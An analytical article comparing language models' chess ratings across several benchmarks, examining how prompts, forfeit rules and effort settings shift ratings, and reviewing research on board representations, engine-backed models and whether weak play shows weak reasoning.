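| Model | Elo | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 0.890 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | – | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 0.915 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | – | 0.734 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.764 | 0.664 |
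| o3 | – | 0.716 | 0.703 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeits at most 19 percent of its games in *ChessBench*. That figure counts games with an illegal move, which are forfeits only if the harness allows no retry. The *ChessBench* summary names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best model but gives the best model's limit as 8.5 percent, which is the figure for GPT-5.4.

The summary also attributes the low ratings to models losing track of the board. This explanation does not fit the table well. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence but only the fourth-highest Elo. Gemini 3.6 Flash is rated 71 points higher than GPT-5.4, although its coherence is apparently no higher than 0.716. Accuracy alone does not determine the order either, since o3 ranks third for accuracy but is missing from the Elo list.

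### GPT-5.5, first and nearly last

A comparison with a second model shows that the lists' different scales cannot fully explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings differ.

| List | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess, April and May 2026 | 1511 | 1532 (medium) | −21 |
| ChessBench, July 2026 | 1149 | 1119 | 30 |
| ChessBenchLLM, November 2026 | 2037 (medium) | 464 (medium) | 1,573 |

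The two models are about equal on LLM Chess and ChessBench. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-5.5 would be expected to score about one point in 8,600 games against the other model. Changing its effort setting hardly affects this, because its rating is between 378 and 523 at every setting where it reasons.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is 888 points lower on ChessBench than on ChessBenchLLM, while GPT-5.5's is 655 points higher. A shifted scale can't explain this, because it would move both ratings equally. Sample size doesn't explain it either, because both medium entries on ChessBenchLLM have a margin of error of about 115 points either way. At least one of the lists must be measuring something about GPT-5.5 that the others do not.

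### What the scale explains

Differences of scale are still large. The random player's rating, for example, is 522 points lower on LLM Chess than on ChessBenchLLM.

As a rough experiment, one can add 522 to LLM Chess ratings and compare the results with ChessBenchLLM.

| Model | LLM Chess | With 522 added | ChessBenchLLM | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1511 | 2033 | 2037 (medium) | ±114 |
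| o3 | 758 (low) | 1280 | 1334 | ±255 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 1087 | 1609 | 1085 | ±397 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 1532 | 2054 | 464 | ±116 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and o3 fit surprisingly well, so the difference in scale may explain most of the gap between their ratings on these two lists. GPT-5 does not quite fit, and GPT-5.5 is off by almost 1,600 points. The 522 is also not a true conversion between the two scales, because ChessBenchLLM assigned the random player's rating without measuring how it would do on Lichess.

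Rating scales can differ in spread as well as in level. ChessArena rated Maia-1100 at 2220, which is 696 points above the random player, but the gap between the two on ChessBenchLLM is 1,228 points. Prompts can't explain this difference, because neither program's play depends on them.

Ratings can also differ within one study. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, apparently a copy of results from ChessArena, rates Maia-1100 at 1979 from 44 games, the same number of games that produced the 2220 rating. The table seems to rate only the games that Maia played. The models it beat are rated about 1440 there, including o3, which had 1948 on the full leaderboard after beating other language models. Beating an opponent raises a rating more when that opponent is rated 1948 than when it is rated 1440. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues sensibly describe Maia-1100 as human amateur level and do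 not infer a human rating from their own scale.

ChessBench's scale is harder to judge because the summary doesn't name any anchors. It compares ChessBench ratings with FIDE ratings but includes a caveat that the two may not be interchangeable. It is therefore unclear whether the scale explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rating of 1149.

### What the model sees

*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist's article on Lichess, describes a harness that gives models memory and enforces legal moves. It argues that language models are terrible at chess mostly because people prompt them badly. This is an opinion, but the prompt experiments in LLM Chess make it possible to estimate how much such choices matter.

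Kolasani and colleagues reported those experiments as scores against a random player. The Elo formula converts a score s into a rating difference of 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)). When o4-mini received the board in FEN instead of chess symbols, its score rose from 73.3 to 95.0 percent, which corresponds to a rise from 175 to 511 rating points above the random player. The table shows the main results converted this way.

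| Change to the prompt | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board in FEN instead of chess symbols | +12 | +336 |
| Earlier moves added | +108 | +32 |
| List of legal moves withdrawn | −189 | −186 |

Each score came from 30 games, so every difference has a margin of error of at least 180 points, and some have more than 300. The FEN result for o4-mini and the effect of removing the list for Grok 3 Mini are barely distinguishable from chance. Still, changing the prompt can plausibly move a rating by a couple of hundred points, and the size of the effect depends on the model.

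These results could explain modest differences between LLM Chess, which offers the list but no history, and ChessBenchLLM, which offers the history but no list. They do not come close to explaining a gap of almost 1,600 points. The effect of showing a model its earlier reasoning is unknown, because none of these experiments changed only that. It might help the model keep to a plan or lead it to repeat a mistake.

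In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) call existing chess evaluations "ad hoc and narrow in scope". The rating lists support this criticism, since each uses its own prompt, opponents and penalties.

### From 8 to 73 percent

The *ChessBench* summary reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8 to 73 percent. The summary calls this the decisive test of whether models keep an adequate picture of the board. But it omits the version of Claude Opus, the number of positions, the prompt and the effort setting, and jonathan repeats the figures without adding any of these details.

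The 8 percent is hard to reconcile with other results. On ChessBenchLLM, which provides no list of legal moves, Claude Opus models made a legal move at the first attempt between 85 and 99 percent of the time. The lowest rate for any model there is 48 percent, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 73 percent is also low compared with ChessArena, where reasoning models given the list made legal moves at least 99 percent of the time.

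One possible explanation is that the figures refer to whole games. A model that makes a legal move 95 percent of the time would get through 50 moves without an error in about 8 percent of games (0.95^50). To do so in 73 percent of games, it would need to make a legal move about 99.4 percent of the time. Both rates would be normal for a Claude Opus model. Alternatively, the harness may have often failed to read the model's answer format. The summary does not confirm either explanation.

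The finding that listing the legal moves helps is more credible than the reported size of the improvement. In ChessArena, DeepSeek-R1 and several other reasoning models also made more legal moves with a list than without one. The list helps because the models no longer have to work out which moves are legal. As the summary notes at one point, the improvement does not show whether a model had lost track of the pieces or knew where they were but failed to work out their moves.

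### Thinking effort

In ChessBenchLLM, changing a model's effort setting can move its rating by more than a thousand points, even though the scale, prompt and rules stay the same. The table gives ratings at several settings, with a dash where there is no entry.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
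| GPT-5.6 Luna | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1585 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |

Gemini 3 Pro's rating rose 1,340 points from medium to high effort, based on 34 and 51 games respectively. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose 850 points from high effort to the highest setting. A rating is therefore incomplete without its effort setting, and the summary doesn't include one for ChessBench. A low setting alone could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's ChessBench rating of 1149, but this is speculation.

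Reasoning effort explains very little of the difference between GPT-5.5's ratings. At the same medium setting, the model was rated 1532 on LLM Chess and 464 on ChessBenchLLM. Even its best rating on ChessBenchLLM is about 600 points below its rating on ChessBench.

### Forfeits against weak opponents

The rules on illegal moves offer a better lead. On high effort, GPT-5.5 made a legal move at the first attempt 97.2 percent of the time on ChessBenchLLM. Suppose a game lasts for 40 of its moves, each error is independent, and the second error at any point loses the game, as under FIDE rules. The chance of a forfeit is then

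1 − 0.972^40 − 40 × 0.028 × 0.972^39 ≈ 0.31

In LLM Chess, a model forfeits only after three invalid replies in a row. At the same error rate, that would happen in about 0.1 percent of games. The true figure is probably higher, since a model that misreads a position may well repeat the error, but the difference in forfeit rates between the rules would still be large. Gemini 3.1 Pro on medium effort made legal moves 99.5 percent of the time, and by the same calculation it would forfeit fewer than 2 percent of its games under the strict rule.

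Forfeits lower a model's rating more when its opponent is weak. A model that forfeits 31 percent of its games and wins all the others scores 69 percent. That score corresponds to a rating of about 540 against the random player and about 1768 against Maia-1100. The Elo formula assumes that a much stronger player almost never loses, but a model that forfeits can lose often even to a much weaker opponent.

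GPT-5.5 seems to have played mostly weak opponents. On high effort it won 12 games, lost 19 and drew 7, scoring 41 percent. That score and its rating of 378 imply that its opponents averaged about 440. Gemini 3 Flash on medium effort made legal moves only slightly more often, at 97.9 percent, but it won 22 games, lost 5 and was rated 1866, which implies opponents who averaged about 1610. The two models may therefore have had similar trouble with illegal moves, with very different effects on their ratings.

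Forfeits probably do not explain everything. At a 31 percent forfeit rate, GPT-5.5 would have forfeited about 12 of its 38 games on high effort. That leaves seven other losses and seven draws against opponents not much better than a random player. To find the cause, someone would have to run GPT-5.5 against the same engine in both harnesses and change one rule at a time.

### Agreement at the top

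The lists differ less on which models are strongest than on how strong they are. A Gemini model led ChessBenchLLM in November 2026, ChessBench in July and LLM Chess in April, and Kelly reported that one led Game Arena in February. These benchmarks use such different prompts, opponents and rules that Gemini models are unlikely to have led all four by chance.

That lead is much less visible on single positions. Epoch AI's results page for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists a score of 51 percent on the chess puzzles, compared with 60 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a record of 79 percent. With 100 puzzles, the nine-point difference between the two models could be due to chance. On ChessBenchLLM, however, GPT-5.2 on high effort is rated 1072, about 1,100 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. There, 99.7 percent of its moves were legal, so forfeits do not explain the gap. GPT-5.2 may find good moves in sharp positions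 but play badly in quieter ones, or it may cope poorly with the longer prompt.

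## Language models that learned chess from game records

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, has a higher ChessBenchLLM rating than many reasoning models released years later, even though it writes out no reasoning before its move. Differences in prompts, penalties or effort settings do not explain this result.

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Legal at first attempt (%) |
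|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 98.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning off) | December 2025 | 645 | 534–757 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82–95 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | −588–−412 | 47.8 |

The model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, but its lead of about 1,000 points over GPT-5.2 without reasoning could not. It scored 64 percent in 118 games, which implies that its opponents had an average rating of about 1540, so its own rating doesn't come from beating weak opponents. A game costs less than four cents.

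The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is the strangest because the two models are more than 2,100 points apart despite having almost the same name and coming from the same generation. Their general reasoning ability is unlikely to differ that much.

Grant Slatton (2023) noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played chess much better than GPT-4 in the week the Instruct model was released. Slatton had tried to build a chess bot from GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1000. Even with descriptions of the board and instructions to think step by step, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked one ply ahead. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct beat Stockfish at a level that Slatton put at 1700 and lost respectably at the next level, 2000. It made no illegal moves in those first games, and a larger count in the same archived thread found that 99.7 percent of 8,000 moves were legal. The few illegal moves make it unlikely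 that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, because an engine would not have made them.

### How predicting text becomes playing chess

Most language models that people use are chat models. Their developers first train them to continue text and then train them further to answer messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is a completion model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. To get a chess move from it, a user gives it an unfinished game record in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard text format for chess games:

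```
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

In September 2023, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a way to play chess with a language model by having it continue a game record. The model adds Black's move, such as `e5`, then a program adds White's next move and asks for another continuation. Carlini also put the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen in the record's header. Records of games between strong players usually continue with strong moves, so this header should make strong moves more likely.

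Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, and the model still played remarkably well. In a new game, the model has no earlier copy to repeat, and the game record doesn't state where the pieces are. To predict the next move well, the model needs some way to work out from the earlier moves which pieces remain, where they are and what a good player would do with them. Training reinforces anything inside the model that helps with this.

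A model that imitates human games can play better than the people who played them. Suppose that 40 percent of weak players find the right move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six mistakes, with 10 percent making each one. A model that learns these frequencies and always chooses the most common move will be right every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024) by training a network on games by players rated up to 1000. It reached a rating of about 1500 when it almost always chose its most likely move. The method doesn't help if most players make the same mistake.

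### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty setting, using the same prompt for each. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the models ranged from a small Llama to versions of GPT-3.5, and that only GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played well.

Dynomight suggested four explanations. Large completion models might learn chess but lose the ability when their developers turn them into chat models. OpenAI might have trained this model on more chess games. Its network design might suit chess better. Or different kinds of training data might compete for a model's capacity, so that a model learns chess only if games make up enough of its data.

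If the first explanation is right, completion models from other companies should also play well, but Dynomight found a much smaller gap between completion and chat models outside OpenAI. A commenter on *Rauno's Shortform* objects that this comparison was unfair because Dynomight gave the completion models a prompt written as an instruction. They might have done better with plain text to continue.

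Dynomight's second round of experiments offers better evidence. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) describes two prompt changes that made GPT-4o, a chat model, play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The first gave the model three examples of a game record with a legal reply, and the second had it repeat the entire record before adding its move. Repeating the record puts the new move directly after the earlier ones, where it would normally appear in training text. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), but Willison found the prompt experiments more convincing.

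Three examples brought back GPT-4o's chess ability, so chat training cannot have destroyed it. The chat format must have made that ability harder for the model to use. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* supports this with experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model at the bottom of the table. One version of the training data presented each game as a single block of moves, and another split the same moves into alternating messages from a user and an assistant. The model learned to play much better from the single block. Critics replied that more training might have closed the gap, and that the effect might be specific to chess in GPT-3.5.

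Direct evidence also supports the second explanation. Willison quotes a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI says that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this explains why no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. But OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4, so we can only infer that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct learned from a similar collection. Dynomight's experiments did not test the network's design or competition between types of data.

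The two supported explanations are compatible. OpenAI's models of that period had probably learned chess from good game records, and most could use what they had learned only when the prompt looked like such a record. LLM Chess omits the earlier moves, so its prompts don't look like the records these models learned from. GPT-4's long run of draws there is therefore a poor measure of how much chess it knew.

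### Reading a board from a network's activity

Good play suggests that a network keeps track of the board, but researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. The network turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Researchers use a probe, a small separate program, to test whether a particular fact can be read from those numbers, such as whether there is a piece on e4.

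The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If the network has only two numbers, 0.9 and −0.4, and the probe's weights are 2 and −1, the total is 2 × 0.9 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 2.2. If a positive total means that e4 is occupied, the probe classifies the square as occupied. Researchers train the weights on positions where they know whether the square is occupied, then test the probe on new games.

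Researchers can use the same weights to edit the network's activity. Subtracting 0.8 times the weights changes the two numbers to −0.7 and 0.4, and the total to −1.8, so the probe now classifies e4 as empty. If the network then chooses moves as though e4 were empty, it was using this information.

Kenneth Li and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They used Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of enemy discs trapped between the new disc and another of their own. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so a player needs to know the colours of the discs to find a legal move. The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million randomly generated games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

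Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01 percent of the time. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the removed games was about 0.02 percent.

The researchers' probe of Othello-GPT misread fewer than 2 percent of the squares. The same type of probe misread about a quarter in an untrained network, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned. The researchers then edited the network's activity to flip individual discs in its representation of the board, and compared its most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and extra moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. They also worked for boards that could never arise in a real game, which is strong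 evidence that the network was not relying on a memorised table of positions.

Li and colleagues had needed a more complex probe than a weighted sum, so the probe may have been computing part of the board state itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a weighted sum was enough. The earlier probes classified discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT plays both sides and stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

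### Small chess models

Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, extended the method to chess in 2024 by training small networks on about 16 million Lichess games in PGN, a text format for recording games. The networks were trained to predict the next character and were given no other information about chess. Probes that computed weighted sums of the networks' internal activations correctly identified the contents of 99.2 percent of squares. When Karvonen removed a piece from a network's internal representation of the board, its moves usually fit the altered position.

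The networks had also learned to estimate how good the players were. This helps them predict the next move, but it can weaken their play, because a record full of bad moves is likely to continue with more bad moves. Karvonen found the direction in the network's activity that separated strong players from weak ones and added it during play. In games that began with random moves, this raised the win rate by up to 2.6 times. The network could evidently play better than it did when the record resembled a weak player's game. A model trained on games generated by Stockfish was also 100 to 200 points stronger in Karvonen's tests, although its opponent was also Stockfish.

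### What critics say about probes

At 99.2 percent accuracy per square, the probe would read all 64 squares correctly in about 60 percent of positions (0.992^64) if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so the true figure could be higher. Where the probe is wrong, the network may still contain the correct information in a form the probe can't read.

Another objection is that the network may track the board with many narrow rules rather than one general procedure for updating it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis that Karvonen co-wrote, found individual units in the network that applied such rules, for example that particular discs change colour when a move is played on one square while there are discs on certain others. Together, many such rules can reproduce the board almost perfectly on ordinary games.

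The rules these models learn can depend on superficial cues. PGN game records mark every check with a plus sign. Prince, in a personal blog, describes an experiment in which researchers removed this sign from the records they gave to a small chess model. Most of the internal signals that had indicated check no longer appeared, and the chance of an illegal move rose to nearly 40 percent. The positions had not changed, but the model had learned to detect check from the plus sign.

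Despite both objections, the editing experiments still show that the networks use their internal boards to choose moves. But the experiments concern board tracking, not lookahead, and they involve small networks trained on one game. Outsiders cannot repeat them on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because OpenAI has not released its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### DeepMind's network without search

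Game records contain their players' mistakes. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to predict an engine's judgments instead of human moves. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend about 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced roughly 15 billion training examples. Their largest network had 270 million parameters and used the same general architecture as language models, a point The Decoder emphasises in *Google DeepMind develops grandmaster-level chess AI with language model architecture*.

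During a game, the network receives the position in FEN and one legal move, and estimates its chance of winning if it plays that move. It repeats this for every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest estimate. The program does not examine the opponent's replies. The network still reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved difficult puzzles that were not in its training data.

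Stockfish searched ahead to produce the training labels, so the network learned to approximate the results of search without searching itself. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is imperfect. The network also does not receive the earlier moves as input, so it may repeat a position and allow a draw in a game it is winning. When it is far ahead and several moves all have an estimated winning chance of over 99 percent, the estimates barely favor the move that makes progress towards checkmate, and the network can play without advancing the win. The researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions, so the rating reflects a little help from Stockfish.

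The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only about 2299. This is hard to compare with its rating against people because the two come from different groups of opponents. One possible reason for the gap is that people resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and the network has to finish the game.

### Queen: an engine's network inside a language model

DeepMind's network outputs only estimates and cannot explain a move. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe a model from Princeton University that writes an analysis along with its move. They named it Queen. It has about 4 billion parameters and three main parts:

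- a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, which represents the position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and plays at a near-superhuman level without search
- SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with little or no chess training
- a bridge of about 470 million parameters, through which the language model can consult Leela's numbers as it writes

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the bridge and some new tokens for pieces and squares. The model answered questions about the current board, then about legal moves, captures and checks, and finally about positions up to eight moves later. It correctly answered 96 percent of new questions of the hardest type. The bridge works much like a probe here, since it has to extract facts about the board from another network's activity.

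The model then learned to write full analyses from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which its rating was 1782. In each of seven further rounds of training, the model suggested three moves in a position and separately analysed the three resulting positions. If one of those analyses contained a serious mistake, the procedure restarted from that position. Otherwise, another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three into a single analysis of the original position, recommending the move that left the opponent in the worst position. The model then trained on the merged analyses.

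This applies the minimax rule from the Tic-Tac-Toe example in prose. After training, the model should immediately give an answer that previously required it to examine the next positions separately. Stockfish supplied a good move if all three suggestions were poor, corrected the numerical evaluations, and rejected merged analyses that did not improve on the original.

The table gives ratings on a scale tied to Lichess. The last two columns show how often a model's first move and its whole predicted line, respectively, contained no serious mistake in 1,000 tactical puzzles. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) supplies the figure for Leela alone.

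| Player | Rating | First move sound (%) | Whole line sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 | – | – |
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2201 | 82.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 2071 | 81.9 | 65.1 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 | 73.9 | – |
| Same stage, text in place of Leela | 514 | 9.7 | – |
| Same stage, bridge not trained to read Leela | 514 | 1.3 | – |

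Each rating comes from 32 games against eight engines. Queen's rating has a margin of error of about 160 points either way, by the formula used for LLM Chess. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much too large to be due to chance, but 32 games are too few to show that it matches the median grandmaster, whose rating Bhaskar and colleagues put at 2730. The ratings also depend on the opponents. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of 2071 is almost 500 points above its ChessBenchLLM rating at the same effort setting.

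### What the figure of 514 means

Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela, the engine network, from the early version of Queen rated 1782, because repeating all seven rounds would have been expensive. They gave the language model a list of every piece and its square instead, and put it through the same question training. Without Leela, it was rated 514. In its headline and table, Novaknown compares that rating with the 2697 Queen reached with Leela and concludes that removing Leela lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but the experiment did not remove Leela from the version rated 2697.

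The 514 rating appears to be the floor of the scale. Bhaskar and colleagues mark it with an asterisk, as they do for another model that has the same rating and lost all 32 of its games. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so the games could not distinguish a poor player from a very poor one.

On the puzzles, replacing Leela with text cut the share of sound first moves from 73.9 to 9.7 percent, although the text contained the complete position. The early version's chess ability therefore came mostly from Leela. Keeping Leela but skipping the question training lowered the share further, to 1.3 percent, so Leela's network helped little until the language model had learned to use it. Nobody has tested how much the version without Leela would have improved with seven more rounds. Language models can learn some chess without an engine's network, as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and ChessArena's fine-tuned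 Qwen3-8B did.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen copies Leela's preferred move and adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen and Leela chose different moves 53.8 percent of the time, which rules out exact copying. But Queen's choice was among Leela's top five 85 percent of the time, and the test does not show where Queen's choices come from when only one move works.

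### Explanations that follow the move

In the published example, Queen's written analysis begins with general remarks about the position, names a best move, and only then discusses variations. The analysis looks like reasoning because it compares candidate moves and follows the replies, but the comparison cannot have caused the choice because it comes afterwards.

The remarks are unreliable. The same analysis places a black knight on f8 and describes it as still on its starting square, but knights start on b8 and g8. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for the accuracy of its chess concepts, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol is not a neutral judge of its own answers, but Queen's low score is consistent with the knight error. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that invented ideas can remain after the merging step and enter the next round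 of training.

Queen shows a similar imbalance on the puzzles. It found a sound first move 9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a fully sound line only 2 points more often. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound about 75 percent of the time for Queen and 81 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lines may differ in length, which would affect this comparison, but Queen seems better at choosing moves than at working out what follows from them.

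These gains did not require polished prose. In another version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's examples with stilted explanations that a program assembled from engine analysis. This version rose from 2115 to 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for Queen at the same point.

### Lookahead without words

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a clear best line to test whether an earlier Leela network looks ahead internally. From the network's activity, a probe could predict the move it should make after the opponent's reply with 92 percent accuracy. Disturbing the activity at the square where that later move would land also made the network less likely to find the correct first move. In these positions, at least, the network was using information about what would happen two plies later.

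Leela learned from self-play and search, so the result may not hold for a model trained on human games. A rating alone does not show how a model chooses its moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rating of 1643 could come from internal lookahead, from recognising what strong players usually do in similar positions, or from both. The same is true of a reasoning model's high score unless someone checks how its written reasoning relates to its moves.

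## What weak play shows about reasoning

Many researchers infer from a model's poor play that it cannot reason strategically. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A system with a general ability to reason strategically would play simple games competently.
2. Language models do not play simple games competently.
3. Therefore, language models lack a general ability to reason strategically.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Duan and colleagues argue roughly this way from the games without luck in GTBench, and Mishra and colleagues do the same with the small games in TTT-Bench. In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues describe "observed strategic reasoning limitations" and train a model on chess to reduce them.

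In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses illegal chess moves to argue that language models lack a world model, a lasting internal record of the things in some part of the world that is updated as they change. He says that a reliable program needs one, and in a traditional chess program it is the board. Language models have no such record built in, so in his view they can only copy familiar openings and get lost once the game leaves them. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent him. He concludes that it "never induces proper world model of the board and the rules".

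Before GPT-4 came out, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to this kind of inference in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*. Gary Marcus had offered to bet that within a day of trying GPT-4 he would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to find them. He argued that the next version of a model usually fixes the particular failures that critics describe.

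One of Marcus's later examples fits Alexander's prediction, although the two were not discussing board games. In 2025 Marcus beat Grok 3 three times at Tic-Tac-Toe, using the letters y and z in place of X and O. In the first game, Grok failed to detect his completed line. By August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could draw 100 games in a row against a perfect opponent, and it also played perfectly when Rada and Lisý disguised the game. Marcus could reply that new failures keep turning up, but Alexander agrees, so a list of failures cannot settle their dispute. A better test is whether each generation of models fails less often on problems that neither critics nor developers selected in advance.

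### Are the premises true?

The second premise was true of most models in 2024 but is now false for Tic-Tac-Toe. It is less clear for Connect Four, where the leading models won every game against a random player but lost every game against a strong search program, which would probably beat most people too. Chess is not a simple game, so a rating below master level has little bearing on this premise.

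The first premise is plausible for Tic-Tac-Toe. Near the end of a game, someone who knows the rules but has never played can check every remaining move. Chess has too many continuations for that, and good play depends on knowledge that a clever beginner lacks. A mathematician who learned the rules yesterday will lose to a child who has practised for two years, but this does not show that the mathematician cannot reason.

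Illegal moves are better evidence than losses because a model needs only the rules and a correct account of the board to avoid them. But illegal moves do not show that a model has no internal board. On ChessBenchLLM, 99.5 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempts at medium effort were legal, even without a list of legal moves. A model could hardly do this in new positions without keeping some account of the pieces. Marcus knew of only one solid case of an internal board, in a network for Othello, but Karvonen had found similar evidence in small chess networks in 2024.

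Inferring understanding from valid moves is also unsafe. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* describes research in which networks made accurate predictions, including valid moves in a game, without an accurate model of what they were predicting. Valid moves are easy to produce in some games, such as Connect Four, where any column with a free square is a legal move. Early in a game, a player can choose columns at random without breaking a rule.

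### Four explanations of a loss

A model can lose for reasons other than an inability to reason. The table lists four possible causes and a result that would point to each.

| Cause | What the tester changes | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol errors | The reply format or the number of retries | More wins, but no better moves |
| Poor board tracking | How the harness shows the position | Fewer mistakes about where pieces stand, and better play |
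| Little practice | How familiar the positions are, at equal difficulty | Good play in familiar positions and poor play in unfamiliar ones |
| Too little lookahead | How many plies the right answer requires | Accuracy falls with depth, though the model reads the board correctly |

Earlier results illustrate three of these causes. DeepSeek-R1's score against a random player nearly doubled when other models helped it follow LLM Chess's instructions, so protocol errors had hidden some of its skill. Qwen3-8B failed at board tracking in ChessArena, where it could identify barely a third of the squares. In TTT-Bench's double Tic-Tac-Toe, QwQ-32B found nearly all the wins and blocks but only about half the forks, which suggests weak lookahead.

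GPT-5.2 played weakly on ChessBenchLLM even though almost all its moves were legal. This is a counterexample to the *ChessBench* summary, which attributes weak play to poor board tracking.

Too little practice and too little lookahead are the hardest causes of weak play to tell apart. An experienced player recognises a fork at once, while a beginner has to work it out. A model that misses a fork may have seen too few of them or may have failed to look three plies ahead, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. To separate the two, researchers have to make the game less familiar without making it harder.

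### Swapping the knights and bishops

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to tell reasoning from recall, changed one of the usual conditions in each of eleven tasks that language models did well, such as addition and programming. A model should do about as well after the change if it has learned a general method, but worse if it has mostly learned the usual answers.

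In one chess test, language models had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, first from the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. The swap changed the back row from `RNBQKBNR` to `RBNQKNBR`. The pieces moved as usual, so a player who knew the rules had nothing new to learn.

| Opening | Normal start | Knights and bishops swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 | Legal | Illegal |
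| 1. e4 e5 2. Ng3 Nd6 | Illegal | Legal |

In the first opening, White's knight normally goes from g1 to f3. After the swap, g1 holds a bishop, and the nearest knight is on f1 and cannot reach f3 in one move. A model that answers from memory will still call the opening legal because it appears in many books and games.

A model might also fail because it ignored the new instructions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked separately where the knights and bishops started. GPT-4 usually passed such checks but still did consistently worse on the changed tasks, including chess. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over.

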